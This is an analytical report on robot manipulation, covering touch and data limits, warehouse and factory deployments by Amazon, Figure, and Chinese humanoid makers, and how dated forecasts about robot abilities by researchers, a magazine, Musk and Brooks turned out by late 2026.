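Several of the new tasks are long as well as delicate. Holson allows 46 minutes for putting on a duvet cover, but according to Understanding AI, Physical Intelligence's latest model could keep a record of at most about 15 minutes. Théophile Gervet, president of the robotics start-up Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that robot companies should concentrate on jobs of five to ten minutes and leave longer planning to general AI companies. Understanding AI doubts that planning can be separated so neatly from the physical work, since people often change their plans because of what they discover while working.

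### Does a robot need touch?

Brooks had argued in September 2025 that the humanoids of the time would not learn dexterity from this kind of data. He objected particularly to plans by two American companies, Figure and Tesla, to train humanoids on video of people using their hands. Video shows where fingers go but not how hard they press. Teleoperation adds little, because operators receive at most crude feedback about force and touch.

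Brooks also draws on the history of speech recognition, which succeeded by learning from data. Engineers first processed the sound with techniques from the telephone industry, which had worked out what a listener needs to hear. Brooks sees no comparable tradition of recording and processing touch, so he expects that even a huge collection of hand movements would leave out essential information.

Holson had largely agreed. He wrote that existing robots had almost no sense of touch and were precise only to within about 1 to 3 centimetres, and he thought that spreading peanut butter and turning a key would require force sensors. Physical Intelligence's robot did both with cameras and simple grippers. The gripper's rubber fingers bend when it closes on something, and a wrist camera can record how far. This gives some indication of force, as does seeing a knife bend or bread squash. Holson told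 Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do.

The results of Xu and colleagues also count against the strongest form of Brooks's argument. Their robot aligned a screwdriver to within a millimetre using camera images and its own joint positions. However, it failed 35% of the time, and the task was hard partly because the best view of the screw came from the camera on the other arm. A sensor in the fingers might have helped with this problem, but the experiment did not test one.

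Figure had emphasised training on video, but it evidently came to think that touch was worth the additional hardware. Its Helix 02 system, from January 2026, used touch sensors and cameras in its palms. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* (2026) relays the company's account of a four-minute task with 61 separate actions. Brooks was too pessimistic about what cameras can do if his argument covers simple household tasks, but he may still be right about human-level dexterity, which no robot had come close to by autumn 2026.

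The shape of a robot's hand also limits what the robot can do, however well it is trained. Physical Intelligence reported that two of Holson's gold-medal tasks were physically impossible for its robot, because the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool. However, *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a podcast from Sequoia Capital, which has invested in the company, presents the company's Hausman and Tobi Springenberg as believing that a lack of intelligence, rather than a lack of good hardware, has held robots back.

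### How large is the data gap?

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, raised a different objection in 2025, arguing that robots had far less training data than large language models. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a language model. Even 100,000 hours of human examples, the upper end of "tens of thousands", is only about eleven years.

The comparison shows how small robot datasets are, but not how much data a robot needs. A second of video from three cameras contains far more information than the few words a person can read in that time, though much of the video is repetitive. A robot that starts from a pretrained vision-language model also doesn't have to learn everything from robot data.

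Physical Intelligence agrees that data are the main difficulty. Its December 2025 post attributes Moravec's paradox largely to scarce data, since nobody writes web pages about how to move an arm while washing a pan. But it argues that a robot trained on a varied enough set of examples can learn new tasks from a small amount of additional data, so the set need not cover every task. Two results support this. On Holson's tasks, less than nine hours of examples was usually enough with the earlier robot training and useless without it. In the π0.7 laundry result, the robot had no laundry data of its own.

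Goldberg's own remedy was to use conventional engineering to make robots useful sooner, so that they could collect data while they worked. Some evidence supports this too. The company Weave has robots that fold laundry for paying customers. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to the pretraining data, repeated missed grasps fell by 42% and interventions by 50% (Physical Intelligence, 2026). Both figures come from companies with a product to sell, but Google's grasping arms and waste sorters had also improved with more data.

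Holson told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence's policies might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. In his experience, each step towards handling such changes takes about ten times as much data, which turns days of recording into weeks or months.

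## Robots at work in warehouses and factories, 2015–2026

A robot can complete one of Holson's tasks with a single good attempt on video, but a warehouse robot has to work for a whole shift. At 600 picks an hour, a robot that succeeds 99% of the time fails six times an hour. At 99.9%, it fails about once every 100 minutes. If each failure takes two minutes of a person's time, one person can look after at most five robots at 99%, but up to fifty at 99.9%.

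If a job has twenty independent steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes the whole job only about 82% of the time. To finish it 99% of the time, the robot would have to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

These sums treat all failures alike, but a robot that notices it has missed a parcel can try again and lose only a few seconds, while one that drops a jar of sauce may hold up the work around it.

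Only around $20 of every $100 spent on deploying robots pays for the machine, according to Ani Kelkar, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, whom Jacobs quotes in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*. Kelkar said the other $80 goes on safety systems that protect people from fast, heavy equipment. On those figures, halving the price of the robot would cut the total cost by only 10%. Humanoids might need fewer safety systems because they weigh less than industrial arms, but their makers still have to show that they are safe around people.

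### Amazon's picking contests

In 2015 Amazon held a contest in Seattle to see whether robots could take products off a warehouse shelf. Each robot had 20 minutes to pick 12 items without human control. The teams knew in advance the 25 possible products, which included a packet of Oreos, a spark plug and a rubber duck.

*Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) reports that about half of the 26 teams scored no points. Together, the teams picked 36 correct items. The winners, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten of these and one wrong item. Their robot used a suction cup, and its software recognised products by features such as colour, edges and height.

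Even a set of 25 familiar products included unexpected variations. Some of the rubber ducks came in plastic bags, which made them look very different to a camera, and the crayons came in two different boxes. The organisers let each team choose which version to use, but a warehouse has to handle whatever the manufacturer sends.

The 2016 winner picked nine of its twelve items, according to *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016). That was fewer than the previous winner, but the shelves were more cluttered in 2016, and the average picking score of the ten best teams rose by 38%.

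The contests, which continued until 2017, left out much of what makes warehouse work difficult, as Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025) of Amazon explain in *Stow*. A warehouse robot may have to handle millions of products instead of a few dozen, and their shape and softness are often unknown in advance. It also has to pack the shelves tightly, keep every item within reach and avoid breaking or dropping things.

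### Robin, the parcel picker

Amazon's robot arm Robin has an easier job. It lifts parcels one at a time from a pile on a conveyor belt and puts them on wheeled robots, which carry them away for sorting. It can take the parcels in any order, so it can start with the easiest.

A neural network first outlines each parcel in the camera image and identifies its material. The software then proposes several picks. Each one specifies where and at what angle to touch the parcel, and which of the gripper's eight suction cups to switch on. A model trained on about 395,000 recorded picks estimates each proposal's chance of success. Conventional software checks the proposals, starting with the most promising, and the arm carries out the first one it can reach without a collision.

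Robin therefore learns which pick to choose, while software written by engineers plans the arm's movements. Robin is trained by supervised learning on records of successful and failed picks, an approach closer to Google's 2016 grasping network than to QT-Opt.

Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, compared this method with hand-written rules that favoured parcels near the top of the pile. In tests of more than a million picks each, the rules succeeded 92.28% of the time and the learned model 93.73%. Robin was handling up to five million parcels a day, so the same improvement across Amazon's whole fleet would prevent about 70,000 failed picks a day. In regular use, the success rate was 98% over more than 200 million parcels.

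By September 2023 the fleet was picking up to six million parcels a day and had handled more than two billion, according to *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (2023), by the same team. This is the strongest evidence that robots with learned software can do paid manual work on a large scale, although they do only one carefully chosen task.

Work on Robin also tested whether a network could find what it needed in the pixels. The successful model used measurements that engineers had chosen, such as the parcel's height, the flatness of its surface and the number of active suction cups. Given one pick that had worked and one that had failed, it rated the successful one higher about 76% of the time. A network that saw only a picture of the parcel did so 57% of the time, hardly better than guessing. That network wasn't given the details of the planned pick, so this was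 not a fair test of deep networks in general. Amazon later combined both kinds of information in *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025). But *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025), which describes a newer method already in use on the fleet, still lists the lack of rich visual information as a limitation.

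Some of these ideas came from university research that also led to start-ups. Li and colleagues say that work by Jeff Mahler and others on predicting grasp quality inspired many parts of their system. Mahler became chief technology officer of Ambi Robotics, which sells parcel-sorting robots. Pieter Abbeel's company Covariant, originally called Embodied Intelligence, also focused on warehouse picking. In August 2024 Amazon hired Abbeel and two of his co-founders and licensed Covariant's models.

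### Putting products on shelves and taking them off

Handling loose products is harder than handling parcels. Amazon's workers put items on fabric shelves more than 14 billion times a year. The shelves' compartments are often nearly full, and elastic bands across the front keep things from falling out. A person usually holds back the bands and makes room with one hand while pushing the new item in with the other.

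Amazon's engineers divided this work among several machines. One turns the item to face the right way and another pulls the bands apart. A third grips the item between two small conveyor belts and pushes the compartment's contents aside with a metal plank. It then runs the belts to feed the item into the gap.

Neural networks estimate from camera images how much space the robot could make. Engineers programmed the movements by hand, such as sweeping items sideways or flipping up a fallen book. Force sensors let the robot check whether the gap is big enough before it lets go of the item. Hudson and colleagues also tested a model that learned from experience which combinations of item, compartment and movement were likely to work. It increased the number of items stored per hour by about 7%.

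The table shows what happened in 100,000 attempts at a working warehouse:

| Result | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| The robot stored the item correctly | 85.9% |
| The robot failed but kept hold of the item for another try | 9.3% |
| Something fell on the floor | 3.8% |
| The robot damaged something | 0.2% |
| Other problems, such as an item sticking out | 0.8% |

The robots succeeded in 86% of their attempts. In March 2025 they stored an average of 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. They came this close despite the failures because most failures only delayed the work. The more serious failures, nearly 5% of attempts, came to about a dozen per robot per hour. Hudson and colleagues write that a robot like this is commercially viable only if it very seldom damages goods.

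The robots also needed a person to check the items and hand them over. One person could supply three robots, which together stored about 670 items an hour, 2.8 times as many as someone working by hand. The actual labour saving was smaller, because people also had to deal with dropped goods, breakdowns and unsuitable items. Amazon had designed the system for 80% of its products. It also expected that leaving the top shelves to robots would save workers from using a stepladder and make the rest of their work about 4.5% faster.

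Robots did worse at taking products off the shelves. Vulcan, Amazon's family of arms with force sensors, succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts (90.9%) between January and March 2025, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). About 19.4% of requests went to people without an attempt because the software could not find a workable plan. If the robot attempted all the others, it fulfilled about 73% of all requests. Handing a request to a person can also mean sending the whole shelf on another trip, which adds to floor traffic.

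In October 2026 Scott Dresser, the head of Amazon's robotics division, said that the company had more than a million robots. Most move shelves and parcels, and only a few thousand are arms that pick things up. Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) reports that Amazon expected to more than double its number of arms that year, but did not plan to extend its Vulcan robot beyond two sites, in Spokane and Hamburg, until 2027. Amazon also employed more than 1.5 million people.

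Amazon has also given up on robots that it had presented as successes. In October 2025 it announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinated several arms to sort packages for same-day delivery (Greenawalt, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*, 2025). According to TechRadar's *Amazon cans a major warehouse robotics project*, Amazon credited AI with cutting the development time to about a year. TechRepublic's *Amazon Shelves Blue Jay Warehouse Robot Months After Its Debut* (2026) relays a report that the company shelved it in January 2026. Amazon confirmed the following month that it no longer used the robot, but said it would use the underlying technology elsewhere.

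### Humanoids at BMW

According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, conventional automation requires an engineering project whenever the product or layout changes. Makers of humanoids hope to sell a machine that can move from one job to another without one.

The American company Figure ran one of the best-documented trials, at BMW's factory in South Carolina. After an early test, BMW Group said it had no Figure robots at the plant and no definite timetable for bringing any. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, claimed that a "fleet" of its robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March, a Figure robot had only practised there outside production hours. It then moved into live production, but it was still one robot doing one limited job.

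At a BMW factory, Figure AI's robots loaded sheet-metal parts onto a frame for welding and had to place them to within 5 millimetres. The company's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that they worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday and loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours. That is about 72 parts an hour, or one set of three every 150 seconds, while BMW's line required a set every 84 seconds. The robots may have spent some of the time waiting, so these figures don't show how fast they could work.

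Figure set targets of more than 99% correct loading and no interventions during a shift, but it did not publish results for either. At about 240 sets a shift, 99% would still mean two or three bad loads. The robot's forearm broke more often than any other part. Even so, months of regular work on an active production line are much stronger evidence than a video.

Figure returned to the plant in 2026 with a new model. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) describes this as a first demonstration of a different task, in which the robot takes components out of containers and puts them in trolleys. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* quotes BMW's Ulrich Wieland as saying "they're still slower than humans", although he stressed that development was moving quickly.

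### How fast other robots work

City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese bearing factory where humanoids made by Leju load parts, and Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) covers trials in several other industries. In *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*, Jacobs reports an admission by the Chinese company UBTech about its own product. In May 2026, a reporter from Understanding AI watched a robot made by the Chinese company Galbot in a pharmacy warehouse.

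| Robot | Job | Speed | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leju Kuavo | Loading bearing parts | 35–40 seconds; a skilled worker takes about 15 | City News Service |
| PIABOT G2 | Tapping holes in seat-belt parts | As little as 12.9 seconds; a worker took about 18 | Xinhua, on a company trial |
| Galbot | Taking boxes off a shelf and putting them in a chute | About 40 seconds; half that at newer sites | Understanding AI; Galbot for the newer sites |
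| UBTech Walker S2 | Moving parts, stacking boxes and similar work | 30–50% of a worker's productivity | UBTech |

The G2 has the strongest results. It beat a worker's time on the seat-belt parts and, according to its maker, completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics manufacturer without an error. A robot with a true failure rate of about 0.13%, or roughly one failure every three hours, could still complete a run of that length without an error. That rate would be good enough for many factories. But the company chose which trial to publicise, and both jobs were narrow and repetitive.

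Leju's robots loaded more than 60,000 parts with a success rate above 98%, and City News Service reported that they had been operating for a year. But they accumulated only about 1,000 hours. If that is the total for the dozen or so robots, as the number of parts suggests, each robot worked for about two weeks that year. At first the robots couldn't hold the parts steadily, and they needed about 15,000 practice grasps to correct this. Oil stains, changing light and people walking past then made the work harder in the factory than in the laboratory.

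Galbot's robot picks 90 items an hour at 40 seconds an item, and would pick 180 at 20 seconds. Galbot had to train it for every new product the pharmacy added. A pharmacy with a stable range of products might accept this, but one that changes its stock every week would pay for a lot of training.

The American company Agility has concentrated on one simple job for its two-legged robot Digit, which is carrying totes, the plastic crates used in warehouses. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites company reports that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes for the logistics firm GXO. A single robot moving one tote a minute would need about ten months of 40-hour weeks to do this. The total therefore suggests sustained work, but we can't calculate the robots' speed from it without knowing how many were used and for how many hours.

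Xiaomi, the Chinese phone and car maker, came close to showing humanoids working a complete shift. In March 2026 one of its humanoids fastened nuts in a car factory for three hours with a 90.2% success rate, and by July the company was reporting 98%. On 3 November it released a video of humanoids sorting console covers for eight hours. Estado de Minas' *Xiaomi anuncia jornada de oito horas de robô humanoide em fábrica* (2026) notes that Xiaomi did not give the number of parts, the success rate or whether people had to intervene. The recording was not continuous, and some of it ran at 100 times normal speed, according to Playtech's *Roboții umanoizi Xiaomi au muncit opt ore într-o fabrică auto* (2026). When one part fell, a robot on wheels helped the humanoids. Xiaomi said that the robots had met the workstation's daily needs, but it did not publish enough for a buyer to work out the cost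 per part.

Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks under remote control in 2024. In 2026, Tesla ended production of two car models at its California factory to make room for building Optimus. This shows that Tesla is willing to spend money on the robot, but it is not evidence that Optimus can do a factory job.

### Orders, deliveries and pilots

The largest numbers in news reports usually refer to robots that nobody has yet put to work. Hexagon, a Swedish technology group, has a plan with the parts maker Schaeffler that could eventually put 1,000 of Hexagon's Aeon robots to work. In *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory* (Koetsier, 2026), Arnaud Robert, the head of Hexagon's robotics division, says the robots would work across several factories, despite the title. They move on wheels instead of legs. Robert says he cares most about the speed of each cycle and the number of human interventions.

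GXO's agreement with the American company Apptronik, which covers up to 1,000 humanoids over four years, is also conditional on successful trials (Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026)). GXO would pay for the robots as a service, which leaves more of the risk with Apptronik than a sale would.

Other carmakers are still at the pilot stage. In November 2026 Volvo was training Hexagon's Aeon robots at its factory in Ghent to place components in two fixtures. eWeek's *Volvo’s Humanoid Robots Get Their First Factory Assignment Ahead of 2027 Pilot* (2026) notes that Volvo gave no performance figures. Volvo put the robot's carrying capacity at 10 kilograms, but the article found that Hexagon's limit for continuous work is 8, so the robot may be unable to lift the heaviest parts all day. By June 2026 Aeon had also begun handling production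 tasks at BMW's factory in Leipzig, according to Hexagon, but it was not yet in regular production there.

Deliveries are better evidence of demand than plans, but a delivered robot may never do manual work. City News Service expected shipments of humanoids in China to rise from about 18,000 in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026. Sellers (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that shipments had roughly quadrupled, but most of the machines were in laboratories and showrooms. UBTech delivered 500 humanoids in 2025. Marco Wang, an analyst in Shanghai, said that most deployments in China were still state-funded pilots and proof-of-concept tests.

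### Why companies buy slow robots

A robot that is half as productive as a person can still do a full day's work if it runs for longer. At 30–50% of a person's productivity, a UBTech robot working 20 hours a day would produce as much as a person does in six to ten hours. The Walker S2 can change its own battery, but somebody has to change its hands when it switches tasks. To work 20 hours a day, it would also have to avoid breaking down, and somebody would have to be on call at night.

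Some factories can't find enough workers. Lou Lingtong, general manager of Aitu, a Chinese company that makes robots for garment factories, told Xinhua that far more people leave the industry each year than robots replace. Aitu's robots successfully separate pieces of fabric 97% of the time, for one kind of product and one type of cloth. Aitu, which sells the robots, estimates that each pays for itself in about 18 months, but they are still in production trials.

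A fixed arm can load a part in as little as 10 seconds, much faster than a humanoid. But many small factories that often switch products still load parts by hand, according to City News Service. A slower robot could be worth having there if it took less time to adapt to a new product than a fixed arm, though the 15,000 practice grasps at the bearing factory suggest that adapting one can also take a long time.

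Buyers may also want to gain experience or keep up with competitors. Michael Tam of UBTech suggested that the carmaker BYD could fall behind if Tesla used its own humanoids and BYD had none. He also said that robots at work collect data that help improve later models. These are sensible reasons to buy a few machines, but they don't show that the machines are already cheaper than workers.

Ben Armstrong, who studies manufacturing at MIT, thinks many repetitive jobs don't need a humanoid robot. He called the humanoid a potential "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". General Motors has been testing robots with arms and hands but no legs. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, reports that conventional software still prevails on factory lines and that most learning-based methods had been tested only in simulators and laboratories.

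Customers are nevertheless paying for some robots with learned skills. Skild AI, which develops software for many kinds of robot, reported more than 60 paying customers ten months after its first commercial deployment, and about 90% of its revenue came from work that was mainly manipulation. Weave's laundry-folding robots work in several San Francisco laundromats. Kaan Dogrusoz, who leads Weave, compared two-legged humanoids to Apple's Newton, a 1990s handheld computer that sold poorly years before smartphones succeeded with the same idea.

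## The dated forecasts and how they turned out

A prediction that robots will eventually do most manual work can hardly be proved wrong unless it gives a date. Machine learning researchers, a magazine, an entrepreneur and a well-known sceptic all made dated forecasts about robots, and some of those dates had passed by December 2026.

### How the 2016 survey worked

In May and June 2016, a few months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a team led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports the answers of the 352 who replied.

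Respondents estimated when each of 32 narrow tasks would be feasible, and between 24 and 52 people answered for each task. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Some respondents named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The team drew a smooth curve of probability rising over time from each person's three answers, then averaged the curves and took the point at which the average reached 50%.

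The survey's forecasts put this point in early 2022 for folding laundry (5.6 years after the survey), late 2024 for assembling LEGO (8.4 years), and early 2028 for a two-legged robot winning a 5-kilometre race (11.8 years). For the whole job of a retail salesperson, the forecast was 2031.

If researchers judge well, about half of all tasks should still be undone when their 50% dates arrive. The respondents were also quite unsure about timing. Their averaged probability curve for laundry reached 25% in 2018 and 75% in late 2030, so robots still being unable to do the job in 2026 would be well within the range they considered likely.

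The form of the question also changed the answers. For laundry, 14 people estimated how many years it would take to reach a 90% chance of success, and their median answer was ten years. The 16 people who instead estimated the chance of success within ten years gave a median of only 55%.

The survey covered machine learning rather than robotics, so few of the respondents are likely to have worked with robots professionally. Grace and colleagues point to a 2017 survey in which roboticists and other AI experts gave similar dates for machines that could do everything people do. That doesn't show that the two groups would also have agreed on when machines could do a specific task such as laundry.

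### How the dates changed

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed a similar group in late 2019. They asked when each task would be "achieved and made public", which is easier to check than whether a laboratory could do it. AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey almost exactly in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a larger round from autumn 2023 with 2,778 respondents.

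The dates depend on how researchers combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. Zhang and colleagues preferred to take the median across respondents of the numbers that define each curve, because extreme answers affect a median less than an average. They published results using both the median and the average, and also recalculated the 2016 answers.

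| Task | 2016, averaged curves | 2016, median method | 2019, averaged curves | 2019, median method | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | Early 2022 | Early 2024 | Late 2025 | Early 2026 | By 2033 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | Late 2024 | Early 2035 | Late 2026 | Mid-2028 | By 2033 |
| Win a 5-kilometre race | Early 2028 | – | Not asked | Not asked | By 2033 |

The 2023 entries are upper limits because all three tasks were among those with at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

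For the LEGO task, the choice of method changes the 2016 date by more than ten years. Averaging the curves makes the 2019 respondents look more cautious than those of 2016, while the median method makes them look much more optimistic. The two groups also judged slightly different tasks, since the 2016 question required non-specialised robot hardware and the 2019 question allowed specialised hardware.

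The laundry forecasts were more consistent. Respondents put laundry a little under six years away in 2016 and still about six years away in 2019. The stricter 2019 question may explain some of the delay, since a laboratory might be able to do something before it actually does it. But five people answered the laundry question in both surveys, and their combined date moved about five years later by either method. That is too few people to show a trend, but it is weak evidence that researchers had noticed the slow progress.

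Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT rose to prominence, the dates by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do each of 32 repeated tasks moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. The 2023 respondents still expected robots to take much longer to master some manual work than to learn to fold clothes. They gave a robot a 50% chance of being able to wire a new house without human help by about 2040, 17 years after the survey.

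### The 5-kilometre race

The race task was for a two-legged robot to "beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets". Nobody has staged exactly that contest, but Honor's robot Lightning ran the 21.1-kilometre Beijing half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds in April 2026. At that pace, 5 kilometres take 11 minutes and 57 seconds.

Joshua Cheptegei set a human record of 12 minutes and 35 seconds for 5,000 metres on a track in 2020, and Berihu Aregawi ran a record 12 minutes and 49 seconds for 5 kilometres on the road in 2021. At its average pace, Lightning would cover the distance more than half a minute faster than either of them.

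Even if Lightning started slowly, it must have run some 5-kilometre stretch faster than Cheptegei's record. If it had taken 12 minutes and 35 seconds or longer for each of the first four 5-kilometre stretches, it would have had at most six seconds left for the final 1.1 kilometres. However, it had a running start for every stretch but the first, which a 5-kilometre race would not allow.

Lightning fell near the end and people helped it up, which is a harder objection to answer. However, its average pace includes the time it lost, and a 5-kilometre race would have ended long before the point where it fell. The 2016 question was about speed, so one fast robot is enough to show feasibility, even if many others crashed. The help would undermine a claim that robots can run unattended, but nobody in the survey had to forecast that.

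The forecast therefore came true about two years before its 50% date. It may have come true even earlier, because "feasible" includes anything a well-funded laboratory could have built within the following year. In April 2025 the fastest robot took more than two and a half hours to cover the same distance, and few spectators would have guessed that the forecast was close to coming true.

### Laundry, LEGO and shop work

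In 2016, researchers expected a robot to match a shop worker at folding clothes about six years before one outran the best human athletes, but the running milestone came first. By December 2026, robots were folding laundry for paying customers, but there was no public evidence that any robot folded "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". Physical Intelligence had allowed its robot up to 200 seconds to fold a T-shirt or a pair of shorts, which takes a practised shop worker a fraction of that time.

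The folding task was probably late, but this isn't certain. The question didn't rule out the fast folding machines that commercial laundries have long used, although a person usually has to lay each garment flat for them, and picking a shirt out of a heap and spreading it is most of the difficulty. A rich laboratory might also have reached shop speed within a year if it had worked on nothing else, but nobody can check this.

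No robot is known to have built whatever LEGO set it was handed by following the instructions. Robot arms had learned to stack bricks, but that is far short of building "any LEGO set", which includes models with thousands of small parts. The timing is harder to judge, because the forecast is overdue if its 50% date was late 2024 but still has eight years to go if that date was 2035.

The retail date of 2031 is also in the future, but respondents disagreed widely about it. Those who took their first degree in Asia gave a 50% date of 2026, ten years after the survey, while those who took theirs in North America gave one about twenty years after it. A salesperson has to talk to customers and handle goods. Language models had made the talking much easier to automate, but robots were still slower than people at fetching boxes from a shelf, so they could not handle goods "better and more cheaply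 than human workers". The earlier date therefore looks too optimistic.

A Brier score roughly measures such errors. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The respondents who gave probabilities put the chance of success within ten years at an average of 58% for laundry and 56% for LEGO. If neither was feasible by mid-2026, those forecasts score 0.34 and 0.31. The averaged curve for the race was still below 50% in April 2026, so it also scores above 0.25.

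On these three tasks, the researchers' forecasts were slightly worse than a coin toss. They expected too much progress in manipulation and too little in legged movement. Three tasks are far too few to judge the whole survey, and the researchers' forecasts for other kinds of AI were often better or wrong in the opposite direction. Their answers implied that about four of the tasks covered by Zhang and colleagues would be achieved by January 2022. Two were, Atari games and poker, a shortfall that chance could explain.

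*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, written about five and a half years after the survey, found that robotics and game playing had progressed more slowly than the experts predicted, and text generation and coding more quickly. It still gave the experts some credit for knowing which fields would advance fastest. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander is more generous, joking that the only people who predicted the AI revolution were the 352 experts whom someone had asked, though his praise fits the results on language better than those on laundry.

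### A magazine's availability labels

MIT Technology Review publishes a yearly list of ten breakthrough technologies, and for several years it estimated when each would be available. In 2016 it estimated that "robots that teach each other" would be available in three to five years. In 2017 it estimated one to two years for reinforcement learning, and in 2019 it estimated three to five years for robot dexterity, with OpenAI's robot hand as a leading example.

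The 2016 label referred to robots that learn a task and pass on what they have learned to other robots. Google's grasping arms were already pooling their attempts in the laboratory that year. Amazon was using a model trained on its robots' recorded picks across a working fleet by 2023, about two years after the end of the magazine's range. The forecast was a near miss if "available" means working commercially, but if laboratory use is enough, the technology was already available in 2016 and the label was not a forecast.

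Reinforcement learning was in practical use at Google by early 2018, when Irpan cited a project to save power in data centres. Its clearest commercial uses in walking robots came after 2019. The label was therefore accurate if it covered any practical use, but not if it meant use in robots.

The magazine's forecast for dexterity, 2022 to 2024, was the least accurate. OpenAI closed its robotics team before 2022, and in 2024 Tang and colleagues still found no general ability to pick up and place new objects in unprepared surroundings. Grippers that could pick parcels were on sale, but they had already been on sale in 2019, so they can't be what the magazine was forecasting.

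### Musk's dates for Optimus

When Elon Musk announced Tesla's humanoid in August 2021, he said the company would probably have a prototype the next year. A rough prototype walked and waved on stage in September 2022, so this forecast was correct.

His forecasts of useful work fared worse. In July 2024 he wrote on X that Tesla would have "genuinely useful humanoid robots in low production for Tesla internal use next year". In January 2025 he told investors that he expected Tesla to build several thousand Optimus robots that year and was confident they would be doing useful things by the end of it. A year later, he told investors that Optimus was not in material use in Tesla's factories. The best evidence in the forecasts' favour is that the robots had done some basic tasks there.

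The 2024 post also mentioned high production for other companies in 2026, but Musk qualified this with "hopefully". Because he gave no probability, it would be unfair to count this as a failed prediction, or as a successful one if Tesla had sold the robots.

Musk was right about building a robot but wrong about making it useful. Tesla could build a prototype by spending money on motors, batteries and engineers, but useful work also required a control policy that nobody yet knew how to train. Musk runs Tesla and was raising expectations for it, so his dates don't represent neutral opinion.

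### The sceptics

Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review it every New Year's Day until 2050. For many entries he gave a "no earlier than" year, before which he thought the event would not happen. He expected dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 but by 2040, and added "I hope!" to the later date.

This contradicted the magazine's label of 2019, and Brooks was closer. His lower limit has not been fully tested, though, since good hands could still go on general sale before 2030. A "no earlier than" forecast is also easier to score well on, because every year without the event counts in its favour. Someone who forecast "no earlier than 2100" for everything would have an excellent record for decades without providing any useful information. Brooks took more of a risk by adding an upper limit of 2040.

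Brooks also predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, before 2026. He seems to have been right. Robots had worked in unfamiliar homes by then, but only in a few, and they moved on wheels. In his scorecard of January 2026, Brooks added a bolder forecast, that deployed robots would remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036. He grades his own forecasts, so his entries are worth checking against the original wording.

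Holson was a milder sceptic, and he was too pessimistic. He had expected the hardest of his household tasks to take at least a year, but robots did most of the list in about three months. They beat his forecast by nine months or more, so it has to count as wrong, just as Musk's forecasts do when his robots are a year late. Holson's longer forecast for hanging up a dress shirt is still undecided.

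### The scores

The table applies the same rules to every forecast. A success well before the forecast date also counts as an error, though a different kind from a delay. For the surveys, the forecast date is when the averaged curves reach 50%.

| Who and when | Wording or close paraphrase | Date given | Outcome by December 2026 | How clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2016 | "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | Early 2022 | Probably late | Fairly clear on speed, but feasibility is hard to test |
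| Researchers, 2016 | "Physically assemble any LEGO set given the pieces and instructions" | Late 2024 | Not done | Clear on ability, unclear on the date |
| Researchers, 2016 | Beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres | Early 2028 | Pace reached in April 2026 | Fairly clear, though inferred from a longer race |
| Researchers, 2016 | Retail salesperson's job, "better and more cheaply than human workers" | 2031 | Open | Too early |
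| Researchers, 2019 | Robot "correctly assembles an IKEA chair faster than the median human" | Start of 2027 | Open | Wording is clear |
| Researchers, 2023 | Wire a new home without more human input | About 2040 | Open | Wording is clear |
| MIT Technology Review, 2016 | Robots that teach each other | 2019–2021 | In the laboratory early, at work late | Unclear |
| MIT Technology Review, 2017 | Reinforcement learning | 2018–2019 | Right for some software, late for robots | Unclear |
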